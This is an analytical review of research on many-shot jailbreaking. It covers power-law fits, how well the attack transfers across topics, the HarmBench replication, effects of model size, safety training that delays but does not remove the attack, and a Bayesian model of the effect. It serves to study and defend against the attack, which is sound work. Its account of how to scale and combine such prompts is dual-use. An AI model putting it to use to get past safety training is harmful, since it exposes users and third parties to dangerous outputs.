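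The method does less well on the other categories. For discrimination, the same two points on the curve give forecasts of 51 and 62 percent, against measured rates of 64 and 68. For violent content, the forecasts are 24 and 33 percent, against 29 and 39. Five of the six forecasts are too low, so a developer relying on them would usually have underestimated the attack. The calculation is impossible for illegal or regulated goods, because there were no harmful responses at 8 examples and zero has no logarithm.

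Anil and colleagues avoid that problem by fitting their law to the NLL of fixed responses, so the example here only illustrates the method. The negative logarithm of the average success rate can differ a good deal from the average NLL. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is 0.9 on one request and 0.1 on another. The average success rate is 0.5, and its negative logarithm is 0.69. But the average of the two NLLs is 1.20, because averaging NLLs gives much more weight to the request that is less likely to get a harmful answer.

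The gap is even wider with long responses. On the malicious requests, Claude 2.0's NLLs stayed between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 example to 64, so a straight line through them can't have a slope much above 0.1, compared with 0.72 for the deception success rates. This is probably because long answers have a high NLL floor. Anil and colleagues point out that the exponents were similar across the four categories despite their very different content. That is suggestive, but the slopes can't differ much when all the curves lie in such a narrow band.

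### New formats and new topics

Anil and colleagues also tested how much the attack depended on its exact form by varying the format of the examples in the insults set. The changes moved the intercept substantially but had little effect on the slope. Measurements of the model's internal activations suggest that it adapts to an unfamiliar format over the first few examples. A filter that recognises only one format would therefore not stop the underlying learning.

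The topic of the examples mattered more. In the experiments described so far, the examples came from the same category as the final request. This limits what an attacker could gain, since someone who lacks dangerous information can't write examples that contain it. Anil and colleagues therefore kept deception as the topic of the final request and took the examples from other categories. Using only examples about discrimination failed, but a mix from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

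One possible explanation is that the prompts are evidence of different kinds of assistant. An assistant that gives only discriminatory answers may simply be prejudiced, so a model continuing its part would not necessarily help with a fraud. An assistant that complies with many unrelated kinds of harmful request appears to comply with everything. However, discrimination was the only narrow source that Anil and colleagues describe for this comparison, and it may be an unusually poor guide to deception.

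Deception was also a favourable case for varied examples. When Anil and colleagues left out each category in turn and tested on it, varied examples succeeded less often than matching ones in most categories, though their success rate still rose steadily as examples were added. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 and found no consistent advantage for varied topics over single ones. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference between the two studies, because theirs came from existing public datasets that the models could have seen in training.

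### A second test on HarmBench

To check the result on public questions rather than a company's private ones, a separate part of the same team repeated the attack on HarmBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built this benchmark because papers had tested jailbreaks in ways that nobody could compare. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 200 are "standard" ones that need no accompanying image or document. An attack succeeds if the model performs the behaviour or clearly tries to. Instructions that contain mistakes still count, because the score measures whether the model complies, not how well.

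The team ran the 200 standard behaviours on Claude 2.0, using its own code and somewhat different design choices. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31 percent of the behaviours. The best of the earlier attacks that Mazeika and colleagues had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2 percent, and direct requests and jailbreaks written by people never succeeded. Combining the many-shot prompt with other published attacks raised the rate to around 40 percent.

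The two figures come from different judges. Mazeika and colleagues judged success with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and the team at Anthropic used GPT-4. The two judges agreed on 91 percent of 200,000 sample responses. In 77 percent of the disagreements, the Llama judge called the response harmful and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 therefore counted fewer responses as harmful on that sample, so using it probably made the many-shot attack look slightly weaker than the Llama judge would have.

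The 31 percent is well below the 46 percent that Claude 2.0 averaged across the four categories of malicious requests at the same number of examples. Different questions and a different judge could explain the gap. Anil and colleagues suggest that the uneven mix of topics may also have contributed. HarmBench has few behaviours in some categories, so a random selection of examples contained little on those topics, and the attack did worst on them. Taking all the examples from the category of the final request raised the success rate, especially in shorter prompts. This fits the earlier finding that examples on one topic usually carry over only partly to requests on another.

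Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial attempt at replication. The people who ran it worked at the same company and published it in the same paper, so it is stronger evidence against a bug in the original code or a quirk of the original questions than against assumptions the whole team shared.

### Is it the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning?

Many-shot jailbreaking is in one sense in-context learning by definition, and Anil and colleagues describe it as a special case of in-context learning in a summary for general readers. Their more ambitious hypothesis is that the same parts of the model learn both harmless tasks and harmful behaviour from examples.

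Anil and colleagues' main evidence linking many-shot jailbreaking to in-context learning is that both follow power laws, which is weak support because many other processes do too. They found that larger models often need fewer harmful examples, which makes sense if the attack draws on a general ability that improves with size. The comparison of the two curves is also weak because they measured the harmless tasks on the pretrained model and the attack on Claude 2.0 after safety training, which could have changed how the model uses examples.

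Evidence from inside models is more direct, though most of it concerns much simpler behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, proposed that most in-context learning in large models comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After "A B ... A", for example, B becomes more likely. In large models, a looser version might match text with similar meaning, so that a new harmful request would lead back to earlier harmful requests and the compliant answers that followed them.

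The paper called its evidence for large models "preliminary and indirect". Part of that evidence was that induction heads appear in training at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes experiments in which researchers disabled heads and observed the effect. These show that induction heads cause in-context learning in a small attention-only model. In larger models, according to the review, the mechanism becomes more complex. This evidence makes induction heads a plausible shared component, but the experiments don't connect them to jailbreaks.

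Kim and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaking involves more than in-context learning. In their experiments on models with safety training, the attack's success often peaked early, fell as the prompt grew and recovered near the longest lengths, whereas learning from examples should produce a steady rise. Prompt length also mattered more than the number of examples or their content. They infer that long inputs weaken safety training more generally. However, their main experiments opened each prompt with an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompts were very long. A version of Llama 3.1 with no safety training became more compliant after harmful examples but not after harmless ones, as expected from in-context learning.

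Prompt length and the content of the examples may both contribute, in different proportions in different models. On Claude 2.0, the content clearly shaped the behaviour, as it does in ordinary in-context learning. If length were the whole explanation, many examples about discrimination should have elicited deception as well as a varied set did, but they failed to. There is also no obvious reason why a long prompt should by itself make a model insult someone who has asked an innocent question.

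Showing that the same circuits are responsible would take a different experiment. A researcher would identify the attention heads that a safety-trained model uses to learn harmless tasks, disable them, and measure both kinds of curve again. If the harmful curve flattened along with the harmless ones, the two would share a mechanism, and a defence that removed it would also impair the learning of harmless tasks. If the harmful curve kept its slope, the attack would depend at least partly on something else, which a developer might be able to remove with less harm to that learning.

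## Do larger models learn faster from examples?

Larger models usually need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach a given negative log-likelihood (NLL), but the reason is less clear. A larger model might have a higher exponent, so that each doubling of the examples helps it more, or it might have the same exponent and a lower floor. Anil and colleagues report evidence for the first explanation in the main text of their paper and for the second in an appendix.

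### A separate curve for each size

For the main text, Anil and colleagues ran the attack on five models from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. They labelled the models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. They fitted a power law to each model separately, and the larger models had higher exponents. They write that this holds on many tasks, but not all.

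The paper doesn't list any of these exponents, so readers can judge the size of the effect only from a chart. The chart also has no label identifying its test questions. Its NLLs run from about 0.1 to 1, which suggests that it shows the personality questions with one-word answers, because the insults had NLLs above 100.

### One law for examples and size

The appendix covers four models from an older family, with up to 52 billion parameters. It starts from the bounded power law, which flattens out when there are few examples:

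NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-alpha) + K

If we ignore the floor K, the slope of this curve on log-log axes is alpha × n/(n + n_c). The slope is half of alpha when n equals n_c, and it approaches alpha as n grows.

The joint law replaces K with a term that depends on N, the model's number of parameters:

NLL(n, N) = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(-alpha_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(-alpha_N)

The first three constants, C_n, n_c and alpha_n, describe learning from examples and are the same for every model in the family. The other three describe the floor. C_N is the floor of an imaginary model with no parameters, N_c is roughly the size at which the floor starts to fall, and alpha_N sets how fast it falls. Anil and colleagues call the floor an intercept, although it is the NLL that remains after unlimited examples. It adds the same amount to a model's NLL at every n, so the gap between two models stays constant however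 many examples they see.

A target NLL can therefore be reached with a larger model or with more examples. Call the target L and the second term F(N). Solving for n gives

n = n_c [(C_n / (L - F(N)))^(1/alpha_n) - 1]

A larger model has a smaller F(N), so L - F(N) is larger and the model needs fewer examples, n. The table uses invented constants: C_n = 10, n_c = 4, C_N = 8, N_c = 1 billion, both exponents 0.5, and a target NLL of 5.

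| Parameters | Floor | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.7 | no number is enough |
| 3 billion | 4 | 396 |
| 15 billion | 2 | 40 |
| 63 billion | 1 | 21 |
| unlimited | 0 | 12 |

Increasing a model's size from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters reduces the number of examples it needs to reach the target by 356. Going from 63 billion to infinity reduces it by only nine, and a model of any size needs at least 12 examples.

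The joint law fitted the results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K accurately, and Anil and colleagues used it to plot which combinations of model size and number of examples give equal NLLs. It did not hold for the psychopathy questions, although the models were the same. Anil and colleagues don't explain why, but the law's constant gap between models is a likely reason. Once a model has fully adopted a persona, it gives the one-word answer almost every time, so its NLL is close to zero whatever its size. If all the models reach that point, the gaps between their NLLs must close.

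### What each answer would mean for safety

On either account, a larger model is easier to jailbreak with examples if nothing else about it changes. If exponents keep rising with size, models keep getting more vulnerable. In the earlier example with C = 10, no floor and a target NLL of 1, a model with an exponent of 0.5 needed 100 examples. A model with an exponent of 0.4 would need 316, and one with 0.6 would need 46. Under the joint law, however, making the model larger eventually makes almost no difference.

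The answer also affects testing. If the exponent is the same at every model size, a developer can measure it on a small, cheap model and use it to forecast how a large one will behave. If the exponent rises with size, that forecast will underestimate how well the attack works on the large model, and the error will grow as prompts get longer.

Anil and colleagues expect the attack to work better on larger models unless developers find a fix. Their evidence on harmful behaviour favours the higher exponents. They report trying the joint law on only one harmful behaviour, the psychopathy questions, and it failed there.

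### Why the two answers might differ

The task is probably a large part of the explanation. The older family followed the joint law on two tasks and departed from it on a third, so differences between model families can't explain everything. Answer length varies greatly between tasks. NLLs were roughly 8 to 18 on TruthfulQA and 60 to 140 on GSM8K, whose answers are worked solutions. A larger model can predict the wording of such solutions better with or without examples, which would lower its floor. A yes-or-no answer has little wording to predict, so any benefit of size has to appear elsewhere in the curve.

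Some of the conflict could also come from how researchers fitted the curves. Suppose the joint law holds exactly, with the invented constants above, and a researcher ignores the floor and draws a straight line through each model's NLLs at 4 and 32 examples.

| Parameters | True exponent | Slope of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 15 billion | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 63 billion | 0.5 | 0.30 |

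The larger models appear to learn faster only because their floors are lower. Anil and colleagues don't specify whether their separate fits included a floor. If the main chart shows one-word answers, the floors were probably close to zero and this effect was small. But a difference in n_c can also make one model appear to learn faster than another. With alpha at 0.5 for both models, the slope at 16 examples is 0.4 for a model whose n_c is 4 and 0.25 for one whose n_c is 16.

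Fitting the bounded law separately to four models takes 16 constants, while the joint law uses six. A good fit with six is more impressive, because separate fits can turn noise into apparent differences between exponents. But three of the six constants describe how the floor changes across only four model sizes, and almost any smooth trend would fit that well. The evidence for a shared exponent is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact form of the size term.

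A bounded law is especially hard to estimate from short curves. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared it with the ordinary power law on small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted whole curves, both laws had a typical error of about 2.7 percent of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest, the error was 6.2 percent for the ordinary law and 11.4 percent for the bounded one. The GSM8K curves had fewer than 32 examples, so their exponent may be quite uncertain.

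The two model families may also have been trained differently. The Claude 2.0 models had all gone through reinforcement learning, which may have affected large and small models by different amounts. Anil and colleagues don't describe the older family's training.

### Evidence from other models

Xiong and colleagues found higher exponents in larger models on ordinary text. They fitted a power law with a separate floor to each of four models based on Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the straight-line error described above is less of a worry. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that larger models improve more quickly over the early part of a text. Both results concern the same ability to use what came earlier in the prompt, though neither is about worked examples.

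Nobody has fully explained why model size should change the slope of the curve and not just its height. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* proposes that the key factor is depth, the number of processing steps a model applies in sequence. Even a standard induction head needs two attention operations in sequence, and more complex ways of learning from a prompt seem to need more.

The researchers tested this by adding depth while increasing the parameter count by less than 2 percent. After every 256 tokens, their model went over the finished chunk again to refine its stored representation. On unfamiliar code, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that made two passes over each chunk matched the ordinary model's best loss with 2.1 times less text, and one that made four passes needed 2.4 times less. Both did worse than the ordinary model on the first 256 tokens and then learned faster.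 So a model can have a steeper curve without many more parameters, although the extra passes also multiplied the computation used in training.

A third possibility is that size and examples multiply each other's effects. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, modelled task scores as

score = f(training compute) × g(prompt length)

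for prompts that fit in the context window. Both f and g have the form 1 - exp(-A x^a), which rises as a power of x at first and then levels off at 1. The exponents are the same for every model, as in the joint law, but a stronger model now gains more from the same examples. If examples raise g from 0.5 to 0.9, a model with f at 0.4 gains 16 points and one with f at 0.8 gains 32.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted this law to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using up to 511 examples. Average errors were 1.0 point in arithmetic, 3.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.7 in translation. They then predicted the scores of five other models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Thirteen of the 15 predictions were within seven points, but Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense reasoning. These are good results for a law fitted to two model sizes. However,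 the researchers tested each of the five models at its context limit, so the results reveal little about the shape of each model's curve. The law also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

Two studies that used fewer examples had less consistent results. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compared a model of about 4 billion parameters with one of about 30 billion in each of five vision-language families. With up to 32 examples, the larger models generally gained more. Some models' performance rose and fell as examples were added, and on complex cases the small Qwen2.5-VL did worse with 4 or 16 examples than with none. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested simple instructions with no examples and with three. In the Qwen family, the models with 1.5,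 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters benefited from the examples, and those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not. Three examples are too few to reveal a slope, but this uneven pattern shows that comparing just two sizes could mislead.

### Separating size from safety training

Research on attacks since 2024 mostly reports success rates, which combine how fast a model learns from examples with how strongly it resists at the start. Kim and colleagues found larger Llama models more vulnerable than smaller ones in some of their tests, but success rates both rose and fell as prompts got longer, so they don't yield an exponent. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on only one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so its results can't show whether larger models learn faster.

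*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) tested a different attack that also relies on examples, using Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer examples for the attack to work, but were also more likely to refuse when given many. This may be because larger models learn a pattern faster and also recognise sooner that it is harmful.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) accounted for models' different starting levels of misalignment by measuring the change in each. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate their own output under a fixed cue in the prompt. The smaller models tended to comply with harmful requests more at first, but the increase in misalignment grew steadily with model size. The paper attributes this to larger models' probabilities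 shifting more in response to the cue. This supports the general idea that larger models are more responsive to their prompts, but it doesn't show whether the power-law exponent depends on model size, because the study used one fixed cue rather than a long list of examples.

Newer models often differ from older ones in both size and safety training, and the two can offset each other. Suppose a small model has C = 10 and an exponent of 0.5, and a larger one has an exponent of 0.6 but stronger safety training, which has raised its C to 15.8. With no floor, their NLLs are as follows:

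| Examples | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The larger model would look safer in a test with ten examples but less safe in a test with a thousand. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would need to compare several models from one family, trained on the same data and measured on the same answers before and after the same safety training. No one has published such a comparison for harmful behaviour, and no frontier developer appears to have published many-shot exponents for its current models.

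## Safety training at Anthropic: the intercept moved and the slope did not

Measuring one model repeatedly during safety training separates the effect of the training from the effect of model size. Anil and colleagues did this in four experiments. Two tested whether more ordinary safety training would stop many-shot jailbreaking, and the other two added many-shot prompts to the training data. In all four, the intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely to begin with, but the exponent stayed about the same.

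| Method | Training prompts | Amount of training | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | ordinary dialogues | given only as fractions of a run | about 32 examples |
| Reinforcement learning | ordinary dialogues | given only as fractions of a run | about 32 examples |
| Targeted supervised fine-tuning | lists of 1 to 10 examples | 1,073 million tokens | 30 examples |
| Targeted reinforcement learning | attacks of up to 10 examples, plus general requests | 200 steps | about 32 examples |

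Training increased the intercept, since the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers went up. The paper's text states this correctly, but one caption says the intercept decreased.

### Ordinary safety training

For the first two experiments, Anil and colleagues trained on dialogues between people and an assistant, with nothing aimed at many-shot attacks. They measured the NLL of insulting replies at five points during each kind of training, and the NLL of answers to the deception requests at three points during reinforcement learning.

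Reinforcement learning seems to have had the larger effect on insults. NLLs ranged from roughly 100 to 160 during reinforcement learning, compared with 100 to 120 during supervised fine-tuning. But neither method reduced the exponent. Later in training, the model was less likely to insult the user after any given number of examples, yet each doubling of the examples still helped the attack about as much as before. Anil and colleagues conclude that the usual training can stop the short version of the attack but not the long one.

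### Could the model just be more confident?

Reinforcement learning can raise the NLL of a harmful answer without changing what the model prefers to do. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the most likely token more likely. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it concentrates probability on the responses that receive the highest rewards.

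Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1, each in a single token. If training doubles both logits, the odds of refusal rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The NLL of the harmful answer rises from 2.3 to 4.4, although the model has learned nothing new about harm. Setting the softmax temperature T to 2 would restore the original probabilities.

An earlier Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), reported the same kind of distortion. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities a model gave to its answers were a poor guide to how often those answers were right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

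To test whether overconfidence also explained the higher intercept, Anil and colleagues measured Claude 2.0 on the insults set at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. A temperature of 1.3 gave the lowest intercept, but the reduction was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning. Overconfidence therefore explains at most part of the rise. The check covers only one set of questions, and a single temperature can't reverse a distortion that varies from token to token. Still, if overconfidence were the main cause, some higher temperature should have reversed most of the rise.

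### Fine-tuning on harmless replies to the attack

In the third experiment, Anil and colleagues trained a model to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts. Each prompt contained 1 to 10 examples followed by a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and training favored a harmless reply in all eight combinations.

The training data included the harmless combinations to preserve the model's ability to work with long prompts. If every long list of examples had been an attack, the model might have learned to refuse whatever followed a long list.

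Anil and colleagues took the harmless questions and answers from existing data for training models to be helpful, and the harmful questions with harmless answers from existing data for training them to avoid harm. They generated the harmful answers with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not been trained to refuse.

They measured the model before training and again after 134, 268, 536 and 1,073 million tokens. (One chart labels these as steps of reinforcement learning, but the appendix correctly labels them as tokens.) The tests went up to 30 examples, three times the longest prompt in training. In every test, the answer being measured was of the same kind as the answers in the examples:

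| Questions | Answers in the examples | Answer measured | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | harmless | near zero |
| harmful | harmless | harmless | near zero |
| harmless | harmful | harmful | largely unchanged |
| harmful | harmful | harmful | largely unchanged |

The first two rows are a control. After enough training, extra examples of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely, which shows that the training took effect and that the measurements could detect a flat curve.

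The curve for harmless examples may be flat because the model already gives harmless answers by default, in much the wording of the test answers. In C n^(-alpha) + K, examples can reduce only the first term, and for such answers C is close to zero. The curve is then flat whatever the value of alpha. This would be a simpler explanation than that the model had stopped learning from harmless examples.

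By contrast, training had made harmful answers less likely, so the model had more to learn from the examples, and it kept learning from them at about the same rate. Half of the eight combinations had paired harmful examples with a harmless reply, which could in principle have taught the model to disregard the examples. Instead, training seems to have mainly strengthened the model's default, as one would expect if it lowers the model's prior for harmful behaviour without changing how the model responds to evidence.

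### Reinforcement learning with attacks in the mix

In their fourth experiment, Anil and colleagues replaced the requests normally used to teach harmlessness with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples, and kept the general requests that teach helpfulness. They started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so that some attacks could produce harmful replies for the training to penalise.

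The conference paper describes this model as a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The version Anil and colleagues released in April 2024 calls it Claude Instant, which was then Anthropic's cheaper and faster model.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" measured the power law every 50 training steps, up to step 200. The intercept for harmful answers again rose, and the exponent did not change. Varying the share of attacks in the training prompts, up to half, did not qualitatively change this result.

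The NLL of harmless answers also rose, even though training had rewarded harmless answers. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style moved away from that of the fixed answers in the test, so the model may have been just as harmless but worded its answers differently.

However, the same could be true of the harmful answers, which were also fixed in advance. Part of the rise in their NLL might reflect a change of style rather than a lower tendency to produce harmful content. Style is probably not the whole explanation, because the NLLs of harmful answers varied more during training (about 250 to 330) than those of harmless answers (about 240 to 280). Attack success rates at each stage would have helped to settle the question, but the published results for the trained models are all likelihoods.

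### Which constant moved?

Anil and colleagues report no significant shift in K, the floor, during either kind of training. This matters because a higher C only means the attack needs more examples, whereas a high enough K could stop it however many examples it uses. But changes in C and K are hard to tell apart when the answers are long and the lists of examples are short. The constants in the table are invented, with C = 60, alpha = 0.3 and K = 240 before training.

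| Examples | Before training | C raised to 90 | K raised to 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 330 | 330 |
| 10 | 270 | 285 | 300 |
| 30 | 262 | 272 | 292 |
| 1,000 | 248 | 251 | 278 |

Both changes add 30 to the NLL after one example. If C has risen, the gap between the old and new curves shrinks to 11 after 30 examples and 4 after 1,000. If K has risen, the gap stays at 30. With precise measurements, 30 examples would be enough to distinguish the two. But if alpha were 0.1, a gap caused by a higher C would still be 21 after 30 examples, which is much harder to distinguish from a constant gap in noisy data.

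The claim that the slope stayed the same is also in tension with the claim that the floor did. If two curves are exactly parallel on log-log axes, every NLL on one is a fixed multiple of the matching NLL on the other. Training that raised all the NLLs by 10 percent would also have raised the floor by 10 percent, from 240 to 264 in this example. The floor would stay the same only if it were zero, which is unlikely for answers this long.

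The paper charts its results but does not list the fitted constants, so readers can't check how well the fits separated C from K. The claim that only the intercept moved is therefore less exact than it sounds.

### Would more of the same training ever be enough?

Anil and colleagues conclude that more of this training will not protect a model against attacks of every length. In Anthropic's summary for general readers, they write that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs eventually appeared, but they don't give the number of examples this took.

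The best evidence for the conclusion is that four quite different experiments gave the same result. Neither training on chosen replies nor penalising the model's own harmful replies reduced the exponent, even when the training data contained the attack. Too little training does not seem to be the reason, at least in the supervised case, because a billion tokens was enough to flatten the harmless curves completely.

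The range of lengths is a more serious limitation. The targeted training used prompts with at most 10 examples, and the tests stopped at about 30, whereas the attack on Claude 2.0 became most effective with more than a hundred. A model trained only on short attacks may not generalise to long ones, so longer training prompts might have worked better. But the tests also included lengths covered in training, and Anil and colleagues don't report any flattening of the curve there. If short training prompts were the whole problem, the curve should have been flat up to about 10 examples and fallen only after that.

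The tests could also have missed a small reduction in the exponent. With C at 60, lowering alpha from 0.5 to 0.45 would change the NLL after 30 examples by only 2, on a total in the hundreds. But a reduction that small would not help much, since by the formula for the number of shots needed, an attack that took 1,000 examples would then take about 2,150. Real protection at every length would require a reduction large enough to see on a chart.

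All four experiments tested particular training recipes on Anthropic's own models from a single period, so they can't show that every safety-trained model behaves the same way. Anil and colleagues accept that qualitative changes to the training might do better, though they expect such changes to be difficult to make without damaging something else. The later experiments in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* flattened the slope on a small open model, with longer attacks and a different mix of training data.

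More of the training Anthropic used in these experiments would therefore probably have left a model open to a long enough attack. The experiments do not establish that fine-tuning in general has this limit, so the paper's conclusion is broader than its evidence supports.

### When a delay might be enough

Anil and colleagues concede that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. An attack that needs more examples than the window can hold will fail, even though the exponent is unchanged.

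Meta reported a result of this kind in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour in prompts that also contained demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, much as Anil and colleagues did in their targeted supervised experiment. Meta found that this sharply reduced the share of unsafe responses and effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples. The models refused few or no additional harmless requests, and most measures of helpfulness hardly changed.

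This is compatible with Anthropic's findings because the two teams measured different things. Meta counted unsafe responses and did not report a slope. A low count at 256 examples could come from a flat NLL curve, or from a steep one that started high enough. Suppose the harmful answer had a probability of 1 percent after 256 examples, and its NLL followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor. The NLL at that point would be 4.6, and reducing it to 1 (a probability of 37 percent) would take about 21 times as many examples, or 5,400. At 340 tokens per example, as in the longest prompts for Claude 2.0, the attack would need 1.8 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold.

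Meta's test may also have been easier to pass because its final request was unrelated to the examples before it. Anil and colleagues had found that examples on the same topic as the request usually work better. Even so, the result shows that targeted fine-tuning can offer useful protection at lengths attackers were using in 2024.

That protection may not last, because an attacker can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues found that some of these combinations need fewer examples to work, and they interpret this as a reduction in the intercept, which training had raised. In the earlier example, doubling C raised the number of shots needed from 100 to 400, so a second jailbreak that halved C would bring it back to 100. For this reason, Anil and colleagues doubt that any defence that leaves the exponent unchanged will work in the long term, even for a model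 whose context window never grows.

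## A Bayesian law as a rival to the power law

The power law describes how quickly a behaviour becomes likely, but not what the model learns from the examples. Arora and colleagues assumed that the model learns in a Bayesian way, derived the curve this implies and compared it with the power law. Their law has separate constants for how plausible a behaviour is at the start and how well the model knows how to carry it out, so it offers a way to check which of the two safety training changes.

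They assumed that the model learns in a Bayesian way. A pretrained model is trained on many kinds of text, and a prompt is evidence about which kind it is continuing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in general terms that the prompt narrows down which task the model faces, and that the best prediction is an average over the tasks, weighted by how plausible each one is. Such a learner needs few examples on familiar tasks, but it inherits the assumptions in its training data.

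### From Bayes' theorem to a curve

Suppose a model has only two explanations for a list of questions and answers, that the assistant in the text is malevolent or that it is ordinary. The malevolent explanation has prior probability q, before any examples. A malevolent assistant would give the malevolent answer to a question with probability P+, and an ordinary one with probability P-.

Bayes' theorem tells the model to multiply the probability of each explanation by the probability that explanation gave to what actually appeared, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. After n malevolent answers, the weights before rescaling are

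malevolent: q (P+)^n

ordinary: (1 - q) (P-)^n

The model's prediction for the next answer is the average of P+ and P- under these weights:

p(n) = [q (P+)^(n+1) + (1 - q) (P-)^(n+1)] / [q (P+)^n + (1 - q) (P-)^n]

In practice, one example may count for more or less than one full update, because examples contain many tokens and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by a constant that they call the efficiency. They write it as K, but it has nothing to do with the floor K in the power law, so it is E in the formulas below:

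p(n) = [q (P+)^(En+1) + (1 - q) (P-)^(En+1)] / [q (P+)^(En) + (1 - q) (P-)^(En)]

With enough examples, nearly all the weight moves to the malevolent explanation, and p(n) approaches P+. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) therefore has a floor of -ln P+.

The derivation assumes that all examples are identical, although real examples differ. Arora and colleagues point out that a power law fitted to average behaviour makes the same simplification. Their full law allows any number of candidate tasks.

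### A prior of one in a million

The odds of the malevolent explanation against the ordinary one after n examples are

odds(n) = [q / (1 - q)] × (P+ / P-)^(En)

If P+ = 0.8, P- = 0.2 and the efficiency is 0.05, the last factor is 4^(0.05n), or 2^(0.1n), so the odds double with every ten examples. If the prior is one in a thousand, the odds start at 1 to 999. After 100 examples, ten doublings have multiplied them by 1,024, which makes them about even. If the prior is one in a million, reaching even odds takes about 20 doublings, or 200 examples.

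| Examples | Probability of malevolent answer, prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The second curve is the first one moved 100 examples to the right. Setting the odds to 1 gives the number of examples at the midpoint:

n* = ln((1 - q) / q) / (E ln(P+ / P-))

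The number of examples needed depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so each thousandfold reduction in the prior adds the same 100 examples. Under the power law, raising the intercept instead multiplies the number of examples. Treating ln(1/q) as the starting NLL gives a rough comparison. The power-law column below assumes an exponent of 0.5, no floor and the same 100 examples in the first row.

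| Prior | ln(1/q) | Examples, Bayesian law | Examples, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 400 | 1,600 |

If the Bayesian law is right, training that only lowers the prior protects even less than the power law suggests. A prior of exactly zero would stop the attack, because no amount of evidence can raise it. So would an efficiency of zero, or a P+ so low that the model could not produce the harmful answer even if it assigned probability 1 to the assistant being malevolent.

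### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial text, where they knew the correct priors. They trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on equal amounts of text from five random processes called hidden Markov models. The models that learned from examples had 22 to 114 million parameters. In each test prompt, all the examples came from one process, and the model had to predict the last symbol of each example.

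The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. Longer examples had higher efficiency, as one would expect, since they contain more information. When Arora and colleagues fitted whole curves, the Bayesian law did no better than the power law, but it was better at forecasting the rest of a curve from its first 5 percent. The table gives the typical error as a share of the average probability, averaged over five model sizes.

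| Share of curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The advantage disappears with slightly more data. With the models' 1,024-token window, 5 percent of a curve is at most about a dozen examples.

The advantage also depends on how Arora and colleagues simplified the law. The full version has 31 constants for five tasks, far too many to estimate from a few examples, and its forecasting error was 18.2 percent. They cut the number to 16 by forcing some constants to be equal. Their chosen method gave the 4.9 percent error in the table, but another that also left 16 constants gave 6.0 percent, hardly better than the power law.

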